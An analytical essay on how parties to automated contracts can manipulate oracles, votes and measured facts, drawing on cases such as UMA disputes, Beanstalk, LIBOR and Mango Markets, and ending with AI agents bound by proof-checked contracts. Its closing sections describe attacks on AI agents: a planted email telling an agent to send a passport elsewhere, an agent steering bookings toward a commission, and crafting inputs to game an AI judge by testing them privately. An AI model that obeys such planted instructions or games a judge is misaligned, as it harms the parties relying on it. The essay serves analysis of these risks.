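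The proof in DECO is convincing only to the oracle that took part, because a user and an oracle working together could reconstruct the key and forge a page. Everyone else has to trust the oracle, so the supplier gains very little if the issuer chose it.

Even a perfect proof shows only which server sent a value. The server may belong to the issuer, or someone may have altered the data on it. The Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, publishes a map of the front line in Ukraine that the betting site Polymarket has used to settle wagers. In November 2025 the institute said that someone had made an unauthorised edit to the map overnight, and that it had removed the edit before the next day's work began. When the edit appeared, people had open bets on whether Russia would capture the town of Myrnohrad. An attestation of the map made that night would still have been valid,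 because the altered map did come from the institute's server.

Nor does an attestation help if the issuer moves the token's actual price, or brings about some other event on which a contract depends.

### Verdicts by vote

No server publishes what the token's price would have been without the issuer's purchases, but people could look at those purchases and form a view. Some oracles settle questions by asking people, and others now ask an AI model.

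Augur, a betting platform that opened in 2018, lets the creator of each market appoint a reporter who gives the first answer, so an issuer that created the market could appoint itself. Anyone who disagrees can stake Augur's token, REP, on a different answer, and others can stake more to reverse that, with the stakes growing each round. If a stake reaches 2.5 percent of all REP, Augur splits into rival versions, one for each answer, and holders must choose which version their tokens will join. The designers expected bettors to abandon a version that had adopted a false answer, which would leave its tokens worthless.

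UMA, another oracle, is quicker when nobody objects. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit. If nobody challenges the answer within a set period, often two hours, it stands. If somebody does, the dispute can go to a vote of UMA's token holders, and those who vote with the minority lose a small part of their stake. The supplier's agent would have to watch for false proposals and have money ready to challenge them.

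The advantage of a vote over a price feed is that voters can disregard a price that the issuer has obviously inflated, if the contract's wording allows it. But the issuer can try to influence the voters instead of the market.

It might simply buy a majority. Suppose an oracle has 100 million tokens worth a dollar each, and the holders of 20 million of them vote honestly. The issuer needs slightly more than 20 million tokens from people who don't vote. That sounds prohibitive for a debt of 500,000 dollars, but here too the issuer's cost is only what the tokens lose in value:

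$$c = \text{tokens bought} \times \text{fall in price per token}$$

UMA's designers argued in 2019 that the oracle is safe if buying a majority costs more than anyone could gain by corrupting it. This works if a false verdict destroys the token's value. Ignoring the cost of trading such large amounts, the issuer loses 10 million dollars if the price drops by half, but if it drops by only 2 percent, the issuer loses 400,000 and comes out ahead. The price might barely move if the false verdict concerns a small, obscure contract. The issuer can also bet beforehand that the token's price will fall and recover some of the loss.

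The gains from any other contracts and side bets that rest on the same vote count too, as Williams and Peterson argued.

A disputed vote in March 2025 shows how concentrated the voting can be. Polymarket, which used UMA to settle its markets, ran a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with President Trump before April. People had traded about 7 million dollars on it. UMA's voters settled the market as "Yes" although no deal had been signed. A security researcher who writes as Vladimir S. reported that a single holder had cast about 5 million tokens, or 25 percent of the votes, through three accounts. Polymarket agreed that the result contradicted its own clarification of the rules, but it refused refunds, saying that the market itself had not failed. Ukraine and the United States signed an agreement on 30 April.

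Vladimir S. called this manipulation. At least one Polymarket user disagreed, and thought the deciding votes came from large holders who vote in every dispute, did not bet on Polymarket, and wanted to avoid the penalty for being in the minority. The large holder had only a quarter of the votes and could not have decided the matter alone. But the second explanation is also worrying for the supplier, because voters who are paid for agreeing with one another will vote for whatever they expect the largest holders to choose, whether or not it is true. In August 2025 UMA restricted who could propose answers for Polymarket's markets to a list of experienced accounts, but token holders still decided the disputes.

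### A bribe that costs nothing when it works

The issuer may not need to own tokens. In *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015), Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, described a bribe devised by the computer scientist Andrew Miller. It targets any vote in which people earn a reward, *P*, for siding with the majority and nothing otherwise. Such a vote is supposed to produce the truth because each voter expects the others to tell it.

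The briber makes a public promise to everyone who votes for the false answer. If the false answer loses, they will each receive *P* plus a little extra, ε. If it wins, the briber pays them nothing. A single voter then faces these payoffs:

| | Most others vote truthfully | Most others vote falsely |
|---|---|---|
| Vote truthfully | *P* | 0 |
| Vote falsely, no bribe | 0 | *P* |
| Vote falsely, with the bribe | *P* + ε | *P* |

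With the bribe on offer, a voter earns more by voting falsely, whatever the others do. If everyone reasons this way, the false answer wins, the oracle pays the voters their ordinary rewards, and the briber owes nothing. The briber needs enough money to make the promise believable, and can lock it in a smart contract that reads the result of the vote, which makes the bribe itself a conditional commitment made by code.

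If voters in the minority also lose a deposit *D*, the promised bribe has to rise to *P* + *D* + ε, but *D* may be small. In 2023 UMA set its penalty for a wrong vote at 0.1 percent of the voter's stake, with the proceeds going to those who voted with the majority. In the example above, with 20 million one-dollar tokens voting, a false voter on the losing side would forfeit 0.1 cents per token and miss a reward of at most about another 0.1 cents, so the issuer would have to promise slightly more than 0.2 cents per token. It would owe nothing if the bribe worked, and at most about 20,000 dollars if it failed, because fewer than half of the tokens can be on the losing side.

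This calculation leaves out several things that should make voters harder to bribe. Large holders would lose money if a false verdict damaged the oracle's reputation and the token's price fell. Voters might also coordinate so that just under half of them vote falsely, in which case the true answer still wins and the briber has to pay every false voter. Buterin discussed this strategy, but it requires voters to organise, and each of them would prefer to be among those collecting the bribe. In Augur, a bribed majority could also end up holding tokens of a version that nobody uses.

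Keeping votes secret until everyone has voted, as UMA does, doesn't prevent the bribe, because the briber waits to pay until the votes become public. Token holders do sell votes when doing so seems harmless. Since 2021, projects have openly paid holders of the exchange Curve's token to vote to give those projects a larger share of Curve's rewards. Those votes divide up a subsidy rather than settle facts, so they are weaker evidence of how people would behave if someone paid them to lie.

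### The Beanstalk vote, April 2022

Borrowing votes can cost even less. Beanstalk, a project on Ethereum, issued a dollar-pegged token called Bean. Depositors received votes on changes to its program, and the program carried out whatever the voters approved. An emergency rule let a two-thirds majority put a proposal into effect one day after submission.

On 16 April 2022 an attacker submitted a proposal to transfer Beanstalk's assets to the attacker. A day later the attacker took out about a billion dollars in flash loans, deposited the money and received well over two thirds of the votes. In the same transaction the attacker approved the proposal, collected the assets and repaid the loans. Beanstalk lost about 182 million dollars. The attacker kept only around 76 million of that, partly because much of the loss was in Beans, which lost nearly all their value.

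The program counted the votes correctly and did what the majority had decided. Like a contract that reads a spot price, it relied on a measurement taken at a single instant, which anyone could change by borrowing money for that instant. The one-day delay gave people time to read the proposal, but it did not prevent the attack because it ended before the borrowed votes existed. Counting only votes held since before the proposal appeared would have prevented anyone from using a flash loan to win the vote. A delay between the vote and the transfer would also have worked, provided that voters could withdraw their approval or users could remove their money in the meantime. UMA makes voters lock up their tokens in advance, which has a similar effect.

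These remedies stop people who have to borrow for an instant, but they don't stop a token's issuer. If the supplier's contract let holders of the issuer's token choose the price source by vote, the issuer could win the vote within the rules, using tokens it had held for years.

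## Events the committing party can bring about, and how law treats them

Signatures, medians and honest voters all bring a reported fact closer to the actual one. None of them helps the supplier if the issuer has changed the actual one. Let *a* be the token's true price, *b* the price at which it really trades, and *r* the price the oracle reports. The error that hurts the supplier has two parts:

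$$r - a = (r - b) + (b - a)$$

The first part is oracle error and the issuer causes the second, so a perfect oracle removes only the first. After the issuer's purchases, *r* and *b* are both 0.50 dollars, but *a* is still 0.40.

A more accurate oracle can make the escape cheaper. If the oracle might be off by two cents either way, the issuer has to raise the price to $0.52 to be sure of getting its money back, which would cost about $17,200 in the million-dollar pool. With a perfect oracle, the issuer only has to raise the price to $0.50, which would cost $12,500.

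Averaging a price over half an hour helps because it makes the fact itself more expensive to change. Many other facts can't be averaged. For example, a company decides whether to pay the interest on its bonds on the due date.

Contracts also cannot simply forbid the parties to influence the outcome. A builder who gets a bonus for finishing by June is supposed to influence the finishing date. It is hard to separate influence the parties wanted from influence that defeats the deal.

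### Rates, defaults and settlement auctions

The interest-rate benchmark LIBOR came from a daily survey in which each bank on a panel stated the rate at which it thought it could borrow from other banks. When the dollar panel had 16 members, the compilers dropped the four highest and four lowest answers and averaged the other eight. The same banks held large positions in interest-rate swaps, contracts in which one side typically pays a fixed rate and the other pays LIBOR.

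Suppose a bank owed three-month LIBOR on 100 billion dollars of swaps. If it lowered its answer by one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) and stayed among the middle eight answers, which were averaged, the average would fall by an eighth of a basis point and the bank would save 312,500 dollars that quarter. It would not have to trade, so the manipulation would cost it almost nothing apart from any punishment.

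Britain's Financial Services Authority found that between 2005 and 2009, derivatives traders at Barclays made more than 250 requests for favorable submissions to LIBOR and its euro counterpart. Barclays paid American and British authorities about 450 million dollars in 2012. UBS agreed to pay about 1.5 billion dollars later that year, and Deutsche Bank 2.5 billion in 2015.

A bank that lowers LIBOR to shrink its own payments acts much like the issuer. But LIBOR manipulation is hard to classify as either a false report or a caused event, because each bank's answer was an opinion about a hypothetical loan, and a range of answers could be honest. In 2022 a US appeals court overturned the convictions of two former Deutsche Bank traders because prosecutors had not shown that the bank's answers were false; the bank might have been able to borrow at those rates. In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court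 quashed the convictions of two other traders because the trial judges had misdirected the juries on whether an answer influenced by trading positions could be genuine.

In 2018, the homebuilder Hovnanian planned a real default even though it could pay its interest. GSO Capital Partners, an arm of the investment firm Blackstone, had reportedly bought credit default swaps on about 330 million dollars of Hovnanian's debt. The seller of a credit default swap, like an insurer, collects premiums and promises to compensate the buyer if a company defaults on its debt. GSO offered Hovnanian cheap refinancing, and in return Hovnanian agreed to default on a very small part of what it owed. A subsidiary would buy 26 million dollars of Hovnanian's bonds, and Hovnanian would then skip an interest payment of about 1 million dollars on them, leaving only the subsidiary unpaid.

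The refinancing was also likely to increase the payout. A swap pays roughly the difference between the face value of the debt and the market price of the company's cheapest eligible bond. Hovnanian issued new bonds that would trade well below face value because they had a low interest rate and a distant repayment date. If they had traded at half their face value, GSO's swaps would have paid $165 million.

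Solus, a hedge fund that had sold swaps on Hovnanian, sued. In January 2018 a federal judge in New York refused to block the deal, because money could compensate Solus later if it won. In April the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, warned that manufactured defaults might amount to market manipulation. Hovnanian missed the interest payment on 1 May. But GSO and Solus settled at the end of the month, and Hovnanian made the payment within the grace period, so the swaps never paid out.

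In that case the party that stood to receive the money arranged the event, so the roles are the reverse of those in the issuer and supplier examples. No oracle could have protected Solus, since a report of a missed payment would have been true. The swaps industry instead changed the definition of default in standard terms published in 2019, so that a missed payment counts only if it is connected with a deterioration in the company's finances.

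The settlement of contracts on the VIX index is a less certain case. The VIX measures how much US share prices are likely to swing, judging by the prices of options on the S&P 500 share index. Bets on the VIX settle at a value that comes from a special opening auction of those options. For evenly spaced options, the weight of each one is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{K^2}$$

where *K* is its exercise price, the level at which its holder may buy or sell the index. An option with an exercise price of 1,000 therefore counts four times as much, per dollar of its own price, as one at 2,000. Some of the most heavily weighted options are cheap and rarely traded. The formula also stops including options once it meets two in a row without a bid, so a tiny bid for a neglected option can bring several others into the calculation.

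*Manipulation in the VIX?* (Griffin and Shams, 2018) found that trading in S&P 500 options jumped when VIX contracts settled. The jump occurred only in options that count towards the VIX, and it was larger in those with more influence on it. Griffin and Shams concluded that manipulation fitted the evidence better than an innocent explanation, in which traders whose VIX contracts are expiring buy the underlying options to keep a similar bet. They based this on several tests, including a comparison with a European volatility index that settles by a different procedure. Cboe, the exchange that runs the VIX, rejected the conclusion. Trading volumes also can't show who held which VIX contracts or whether they made money.

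### The Paris temperature bets, April 2026

Polymarket used a single sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport to settle daily bets on the temperature in Paris. On the evenings of 6 and 15 April 2026 the reading shot up and quickly fell back. Météo-France, the national weather agency, told DL News it had filed a tampering complaint based on "physical findings" on one of its instruments and an analysis of the sensor's data. The police opened an investigation, according to Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026).

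Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* (2026) describes the working theory that somebody reached the sensor from a public road and warmed it with a battery-powered hairdryer. Polymarket's odds had implied a less than 1 percent chance of such a temperature, and an unidentified bettor made around 34,000 dollars. At one cent for a bet that pays a dollar, a stake of about 340 dollars would have won that much.

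On Polymarket, both sides of a bet pay in advance, and a program later gives the whole sum to the winner. Like the issuer, a bettor who heats the sensor gets back a stake that should have gone to the other side. The bettor also takes the other side's stake.

If the hairdryer theory is right, the thermometer correctly measured the air around it, and Polymarket correctly settled the bets using that reading. The hairdryer would have changed the temperature at the sensor but not the weather in Paris, so whether it changed the fact people were betting on or only distorted its measurement depends on which of the two they were betting on.

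Traders and independent meteorologists noticed the odd readings and discussed them on a French weather forum. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that about $1.4 million was staked in total and that each market attracted more than twice the usual volume. Polymarket later switched to a sensor at Paris–Le Bourget airport, according to Allyn (2026). The change helps only if that sensor is harder to reach. If the market instead used the median reading from five stations, a cheat would have to warm at least three thermometers on the same evening.

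### Mango Markets, October 2022

Mango Markets was a trading and lending service on the Solana blockchain. Its customers could borrow against everything in their accounts, including unrealised profits on open bets. On 11 October 2022 a trader named Avraham Eisenberg used this rule to take about 110 million dollars:

1. He put about 5 million dollars into each of two accounts.
2. One account sold the other roughly 483 million perpetuals on MNGO, Mango's own token, at 3.8 cents each. (A perpetual is a bet on a price with no end date.) One account would gain whatever the other lost, so he had taken almost no risk so far.
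3. He rapidly bought MNGO on the three exchanges from which Mango's oracle took its price. According to the CFTC, the price rose more than thirteenfold in half an hour.
4. The account that had bought the perpetuals now showed a huge profit. Mango accepted this as collateral, and he borrowed other customers' crypto against it and withdrew it.

Each extra cent on the price of MNGO added 4.8 million dollars to the buying account's apparent worth. When the price reached thirteen times its starting level, the account's paper profit was more than 220 million dollars. The selling account had lost just as much, but it contained only 5 million dollars and Eisenberg could abandon it. MNGO was thinly traded, so he could afford to push its price up that far. Once he stopped buying, the price fell back and the collateral no longer covered the loans.

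Mango's code applied its lending rule to a price at which MNGO was really trading. Four days later Eisenberg identified himself and called his actions "a highly profitable trading strategy". He returned about 67 million dollars under a deal that Mango's token holders approved by vote. They agreed not to pursue a criminal investigation, but token holders can't bind prosecutors, and federal agents arrested him that December.

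At his trial in April 2024, his lawyers argued that he had not broken the law because Mango had allowed the trades. Prosecutors described an ordinary fraud. Blockworks' *Mango Markets crypto trader seeks acquittal or new trial* quotes them as saying, "The more he pumped, the more he could steal". The jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud.

### What the court decided, and what it left open

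On 23 May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, vacated two of Eisenberg's three convictions and acquitted him on the third charge, as Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reports. His reasons for vacating the two convictions were quite different from his reasons for the acquittal.

The judge vacated Eisenberg's fraud and manipulation convictions under commodities law because the government had tried him in the wrong place. Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico, and the judge found too little connection with the New York district where prosecutors had charged him. The ruling didn't establish that pushing up the price of MNGO was legal, and the Justice Department remained free to consider a new trial on those charges. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out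 that the decision limits the defence that the code allowed his conduct. What a platform's code permits can help define what its users should expect of one another, but the judge did not think it mattered to the legality of trades on other exchanges, which affect people who never agreed to Mango's rules.

The judge acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud, which requires deception, because he found no false statement. Prosecutors had argued that by pressing a button marked "borrow", Eisenberg implied that he would repay and that his collateral was valuable. The judge answered that Mango had no terms of service and that no trial evidence showed borrowing there carried a duty to repay. "There was just the word 'borrow'", he wrote, in a passage quoted by DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. Eisenberg had not misrepresented the collateral's value either,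 because the platform had measured its actual value automatically.

Prosecutors had the same difficulty in the LIBOR cases. Fraud law applies to lies, and someone who changes the fact itself may not need to lie.

Prosecutors appealed. In their brief of 22 December 2025, they argue that the judge ignored Mango's user guide, which told borrowers they had to pay interest and keep their accounts above a minimum level of health until they repaid. They also argue that a fraudulent promise doesn't have to appear in a written contract, and that Mango's algorithm was ordinary software controlled by people, who changed or paused the platform in response to the scheme. The appeal was still pending at the start of 2026. If the government wins, the court can restore the jury's wire fraud verdict without another trial.

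DL News calls the acquittal a rare courtroom victory for the theory that "code is law", meaning that people may do whatever a program allows. The victory is narrow because the judge relied on the absence of any promise and left open what would have happened if Mango had published terms forbidding manipulation. The issuer would be in a weaker position than Eisenberg because its agent negotiated a deal with the supplier. If the agent had also said that the issuer would stay out of the market, when the issuer already planned to buy, prosecutors would have the false statement they lacked against Eisenberg.

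A 2026 conviction in the same city has limited relevance here. Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist* reports that a Manhattan jury took about two hours to convict a man of fraud and money laundering over more than $53 million taken from the exchange Uranium Finance. He was accused of exploiting bugs in the exchange's code. According to Law360's *CyberSec Pro Stole $53M In Uranium Finance Heist, Jury Told*, his lawyer disputed "whose fingers were on the keyboard", a defence that doesn't test whether it is legal to take money that a program releases.

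Laws against market manipulation can apply to conduct that involves no lie. For price manipulation, US courts have traditionally asked whether the accused could influence the price, whether the price was artificial, and whether the accused caused the artificial price and intended to. A price is artificial if it does not reflect ordinary supply and demand, so a court has to estimate something close to *a*, the price without interference. These laws mainly punish the manipulator, though, rather than help the supplier get its 500,000 dollars.

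### The prevention doctrine

In contract law, a fact such as "the token trades below 0.50 dollars" is a condition. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law excerpted in Open Casebook's *Breach*, defines a condition as an uncertain event that must occur before performance becomes due, "unless its non-occurrence is excused". Under the prevention doctrine, a party's wrongful interference is such an excuse. If the issuer wrongfully keeps the price at or above 0.50 dollars at settlement, a court can treat the debt to the supplier as due anyway.

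New York Appellate Digest (2020) quotes the New York courts' rule that a party which causes such a failure "cannot in any way take advantage of that failure". The courts don't apply this rule automatically. In the case the digest describes, a group of buyers had defaulted on several linked agreements, and the court held that the rule did not apply.

The same principle applies to the party who would receive the payment. A homeowner who burns down the house can't collect the fire insurance, and a supplier who dumps tokens to push the price below $0.50 should not be able to collect from the issuer.

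The legal outcome depends largely on whether the issuer "wrongfully" caused the condition to fail. If the issuer wins a large customer the day before settlement and its token rises to 0.55 dollars, it has caused the condition to fail, but no court would object. If it buys 264,000 tokens a minute before settlement and sells them a minute later, the purpose is fairly obvious. An intermediate case is an issuer that announced months ago that it would buy back tokens every Friday, and whose contract happens to settle on a Friday. A judge would want to know who chose the date, whether the purchase was larger than usual and what the company's staff wrote to one another about it.

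The duty of good faith helps to draw this line. New York law reads into every contract a promise by each side not to destroy the other's right to receive what it bargained for. The duty fills gaps in the contract but can't contradict its express terms. If the agreement states that the issuer may trade its token at any time and for any reason, the supplier will have a much harder case.

English law reaches a similar result in a different way. In *King Crude Carriers SA and others v Ridgebury November LLC and others* (UK Supreme Court, 2025), the buyers of three oil tankers had promised to pay deposits once an account was open to receive them, but failed to supply the documents needed to open it. The sellers claimed the deposits as a debt, arguing that the law should treat a condition as fulfilled when the debtor has wrongfully prevented it.

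The court refused. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Paying the price supreme court rejects deemed fulfilment* explains that conditions apply as the parties wrote them. The sellers could claim only damages for breach of contract. The theory they had relied on came from one judge's speech in *Mackay v Dick*, an 1881 Scottish case in which the buyer of a digging machine had prevented a proper test of it. Hausfeld's *King Crude* notes that the speech had long been controversial, whereas nobody disputes the case's other lesson, that parties have an implied duty to cooperate so that the bargain can be performed.

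A party suing for a debt claims a fixed sum, but a party suing for damages has to prove what it lost, so the amounts recovered can differ considerably. If the token would certainly have settled at 0.40 dollars, the supplier lost 500,000 dollars and could claim that amount either way. If the token was trading within a fraction of a cent of 0.50 dollars, the issuer could argue that the price might have recovered anyway. A court that put the chance of that at 40 percent might award only 300,000 dollars in damages.

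Even a favourable rule may not deter the issuer. Suppose that the issuer loses 12,500 dollars by moving the price and that, if the supplier wins in court, the issuer has to pay the 500,000 it owed and nothing more. Honesty is then the cheaper course only if

$$12{,}500 + q \times 500{,}000 \ge 500{,}000$$

which requires *q*, the chance that the supplier recovers the money, to be at least 97.5 percent. The supplier would have to trace anonymous purchases to the issuer, prove their purpose, find a court with authority over the company and collect before the money disappears. If a successful claim cost the issuer another 500,000 dollars in fines, legal fees and lost business, a chance of about 49 percent would be enough.

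### Why a program doesn't apply the rule

Judges apply the prevention doctrine even to contracts that don't mention it, because it is part of the general law, like the rules on fraud, mistake and duress. A smart contract has no general law to supply these rules. The issuer's program compares a price with 0.50 and makes a transfer, and the reason for the price can't affect the result unless somebody has written another step into the program.

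That step is difficult to write because "Do not return the money if the issuer wrongfully raised the price" depends on three facts that are not on the blockchain in usable form: who was behind the purchases, what the price would have been without them, and whether they were wrongful. The blockchain records which accounts bought tokens, but the issuer can use an account that nobody connects with it, or ask a friendly fund to buy. A person would have to judge the rest, and the program would then depend on that person's verdict, a new input that someone could influence.

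The program also changes who has to go to court. The Open Casebook chapter remarks that "self-help is typically vastly cheaper than a lawsuit". If a human escrow agent held the 500,000 dollars, the supplier could object before settlement, and the agent might keep the money until a judge had ruled. The program returns it to the issuer within seconds. The supplier still has whatever legal claim it had, but now has to sue for money it thought was secured.

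### Did the parties accept whatever the code did?

The issuer could reply that the supplier got what it agreed to. Both sides could read the program and knew where the price came from. People choose code partly because they don't want a judge to reconsider the outcome, and a supplier that accepted a price from a small pool may have received better terms in return. If courts step in whenever the result looks unfair, even honest parties can't rely on the program.

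A 2020 decision of Singapore's highest court gives this argument some support. In April 2017 a fault at the exchange Quoine cut its own trading program off from outside prices. A program belonging to the trading firm B2C2 then sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate, and Quoine reversed the trades the next day. The court held that the reversal broke Quoine's contract with B2C2, which made completed orders irreversible. It looked at what B2C2's programmer had known when he wrote the program, long before the trades. But B2C2 had not caused the fault. It had only set an extreme price in case market data ran out, so the decision doesn't protect a party that creates the conditions from which it profits.

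Agreeing to be bound by a chance event is also different from agreeing that the other side may influence it. The supplier accepted the risk that the token would trade above 0.50 dollars. Whether it accepted the risk that the issuer would push the price up to 0.50 by buying the token depends on what the parties said, what the price looked like when they signed and what people in that market usually tolerate. A shorter written agreement strengthens the issuer's argument, as it did Eisenberg's, because a court may have little except the code from which to work out what the parties meant.

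In *King Crude*, the judges applied the condition as written, so the deposits never fell due, but they still left the buyers liable for preventing the condition from being met. By the same reasoning, a court could accept that the program correctly returned the 500,000 dollars at a price of 0.50, and still order the issuer to pay the supplier damages for the purchases that moved the price to that level.

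## AI agents bound by checked code

A court can ask why the issuer bought its tokens, but only after the supplier finds somebody to sue. Agents that deal with strangers online may have nobody to sue. *The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that agents cannot be sued and lose little by breaking a contract, so they should settle through smart contracts instead. In its example, one agent hires another to do a computation and puts the payment into a smart contract, which releases the money once the worker submits a cryptographic proof that the work is complete. The two agents therefore need to trust only the code and the blockchain.

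This works because the contract can check the proof itself, but it cannot check whether 0.50 dollars is the token's true price. The supplier is also in a weaker position without a court, because if nobody can identify or sue the issuer, the expected punishment *qR* falls to zero and only the cost of manipulation deters the issuer. Ciliberto and colleagues note that the people or companies behind an agent may still be liable, if the supplier can find them.

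### Blockchains as commitment devices for agents

In 2023, Sun and colleagues proposed blockchains as commitment devices for AI agents, though much of their paper is about what goes wrong. Much research on cooperation between AI systems assumes that agents can bind themselves to a program or share a mediator they all trust. Blockchains already enforce programs' commitments while opponents try to profit from every weakness, so Sun and colleagues saw them both as a tool for agents and as a place to test agents with real money at stake.

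A mediator could profit by selling an input, much as whoever orders a blockchain's transactions can profit by trading around them. In the paper's example of two cars at an intersection, a car that obeys the shared signal gets 4.3 on average. If its owner bribes the mediator to always send the signal that favours it, the car gets 7, and the mediator could make a profit of about 2 per draw. A single favourable draw doesn't prove bribery, because the signal is supposed to be random. A suspicious price is easier to check, since the supplier can compare it with yesterday's.

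Sun and colleagues also expect agents to be more prone than people to Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many. For example, seven price reporters could all be agents of the issuer. Users may feed false information to their own agents too. An issuer could give its agent false sales figures and let it make promises based on them in good faith.

They describe two ways to assure others that a committed program runs as promised. One is to prove each computation cryptographically, which in 2023 was practical for AI models about the size of GPT-2 and made them 10 to 20 times slower. The other is to watch for cheating and punish it. This takes less computation but works badly when a single act of cheating can bring in a very large sum, and they cite a $20 million loss as an example.

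### A proof for every action

Unlike a smart contract, the Proof-Carrying Contracts of Ciliberto and colleagues also cover actions outside a blockchain, such as sending an email or booking a room. The agent runs inside a sealed environment called the Airlock. Both parties can inspect its software and use an attestation to verify which version is running. The Airlock holds any money and documents the contract covers, and the agent can affect the outside world only by asking it to use one of an agreed set of tools.

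Every request must include a mathematical proof that the contract's clauses will hold throughout the action, whatever the outside services reply. A small program checks the proof, and if the proof fails, the Airlock does nothing. The agent has to find the proof, which may take a lot of work, but checking it is easy. The parties therefore need to trust the checker instead of the agent.

In the paper's main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract caps spending at 2,000 euros, allows the passport to go only to the consulate, and permits only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The agency's agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no recorded rating, so no valid proof exists and the booking doesn't go through. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5, and a second request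 returns the same recorded 5. Later the agent receives a malicious email with instructions to send the passport to a strange address, and the Airlock blocks that as well. Once the agent proves that the trip is booked and the visa granted, the Airlock pays the agency 300 euros without asking the family.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold at every moment, even if the agent is malicious. The proof depends on several assumptions, and the supplier's problem comes from those that connect the contract's records to the world.

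### Where a manipulated price gets through

Let *w* be the state of the world and *s* the contract's records. The parties decide what each record means, which determines when *s* is a valid description of *w*. Fidelity is the assumption that *s* remains a valid description of *w* for as long as the contract runs.

Adequacy is the assumption that valid records that satisfy the contract also guarantee what the parties wanted from it. For the condition that releases money, it requires that for every *w* and *s*

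$$s \text{ describes } w \ \text{ and } \ \mathrm{Goal}(s) \ \Longrightarrow \ \mathrm{Goal}_W(w)$$

where Goal(*s*) is the condition as the records express it and Goal<sub>*W*</sub>(*w*) is the outcome the parties intended. There is a matching requirement for the clauses that must hold throughout.

Simple arithmetic is sometimes enough to show adequacy. Suppose the Airlock records a spending limit for each payment before it sends the payment instruction, and the payment company never charges more than the limit. Actual spending then can't exceed the sum of the recorded limits, so if the contract keeps that sum below 2,000 euros, actual spending stays below it too.

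The issuer's contract has no such arithmetic. Its recorded condition is that the settlement price is at least 0.50 dollars. The supplier wants the issuer to get the money back only if the token would have been worth 0.50 without the issuer's interference. For the trading agent that Ciliberto and colleagues discuss, a recorded price quote is valid if the service reported that price at that time. The manipulated price therefore passes fidelity, because the service did report 0.50. The contract fails on adequacy, because a record of 0.50 can be valid when the true price is 0.40.

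The parties could give the record a different meaning, which would move the failure:

| Meaning of a recorded price of 0.50 | If the service misreports a price of 0.40 | If the issuer buys until the price is 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| The service reported 0.50 | Adequacy fails | Adequacy fails |
| The token was trading at 0.50 | Fidelity fails | Adequacy fails |
| The token would have traded at 0.50 without the issuer | Fidelity fails | Fidelity fails |

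This table is an inference from the definitions, not a result in the paper. The supplier wants the last meaning, but no price service can observe it. Under the first meaning, even a forged price would count as a faithful record if the service signed it.

The framework still helps the supplier because it requires the parties to write down their assumptions. They could add the condition that nobody acting for the issuer trades the token on the day of settlement. Adequacy would then be provable, given an accurate price and the assumption that no one else manipulates it. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest recording whether the parties will prove each such condition, make somebody responsible for it, reduce the risk, or accept it. Here the issuer would be responsible. The supplier would at least know before signing that its guarantee depends on the issuer keeping to the condition, and it would have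 a written undertaking to show a court.

### What isolation leaves outside

Ciliberto and colleagues also assume isolation, meaning the agent can affect the world and the records only through requests that pass the Airlock's check. They count every process that runs for the agent as part of it, including the model, the code that drives the model, and anything these start. This lets them prove the guarantees once for all agents, without examining how any particular agent works internally.

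Isolation still holds if the issuer's treasurer buys 264,000 tokens through an ordinary trading account, because the treasurer is not a process that runs for the agent. The contract could forbid the agent to buy tokens, and the Airlock would enforce that, but the treasurer could still buy them. This too is an inference from the definitions, though the paper warns that restricting the agent does nothing about "unsafe behaviour by a service or another party".

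Such behaviour can also undermine the proofs. Each tool comes with a model of what may happen while it runs, including changes that other people cause. The paper gives the example of a price that moves by at most a certain amount per minute. Suppose a lender's contract assumes a limit of 2 percent a minute. If someone raises the price by 25 percent in a single purchase, the assumption is false, and proofs that relied on it no longer protect the lender. A model that set no limit on price changes would be safe, but the agent might be unable to prove that any useful action was allowed.

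A second agent belonging to the issuer is also outside. It could even run in its own Airlock, under a contract that allows it to buy tokens. Both agents would then keep their contracts while the supplier lost its money. Ciliberto and colleagues consider one agent under one contract and leave agents that share resources to another paper.

Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, describes two agents that each obey their own spending limit but can together exceed a shared budget of 100,000 dollars. One may spend 45,000 and the other 60,000, and neither sees what the other does, so they can overspend by 5,000. Sterling's remedy is a central program that checks every proposal and approves only those that keep the whole system within its limits. A company could run its own agents this way, but the supplier and the issuer share no such program,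 and the treasurer would have no reason to report to one. Sterling's guarantees also don't cover whether the system records outside signals faithfully, so the supplier would have the same problem with the price.

### A model's verdict as an input

Some conditions are too vague to express as a formula. The family wants a hotel that suits it, so the travel contract appoints an "expert", a particular AI model with a particular prompt, to rate hotels from photos and reviews. Both parties agree to accept its rating. The supplier could also use such an expert to decide whether the issuer's purchases had distorted the price. The model's verdict would then release 500,000 dollars, so anyone able to influence the model's input could affect where the money goes.

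Ciliberto and colleagues recognise that somebody could write a hotel's description to win a good rating for a hotel that nobody would enjoy. They suggest testing the expert on borderline and hostile examples, specifying what evidence it receives, and limiting repeated attempts to get a better verdict. They add that these limits still need evaluation.

The limit on repeated attempts is easy to weaken. In the travel contract, the same hotel with the same evidence always gets the recorded rating, but a new description counts as new evidence. Suppose the model wrongly approves a bad hotel one time in twenty and assesses each new description afresh. With twenty descriptions, the chance of at least one approval would be about 64 percent. A cap on submissions would prevent this inside the Airlock. But the contract names the model and the prompt, so if the model is available to the public, the agency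 can test descriptions privately and submit only the one that worked.

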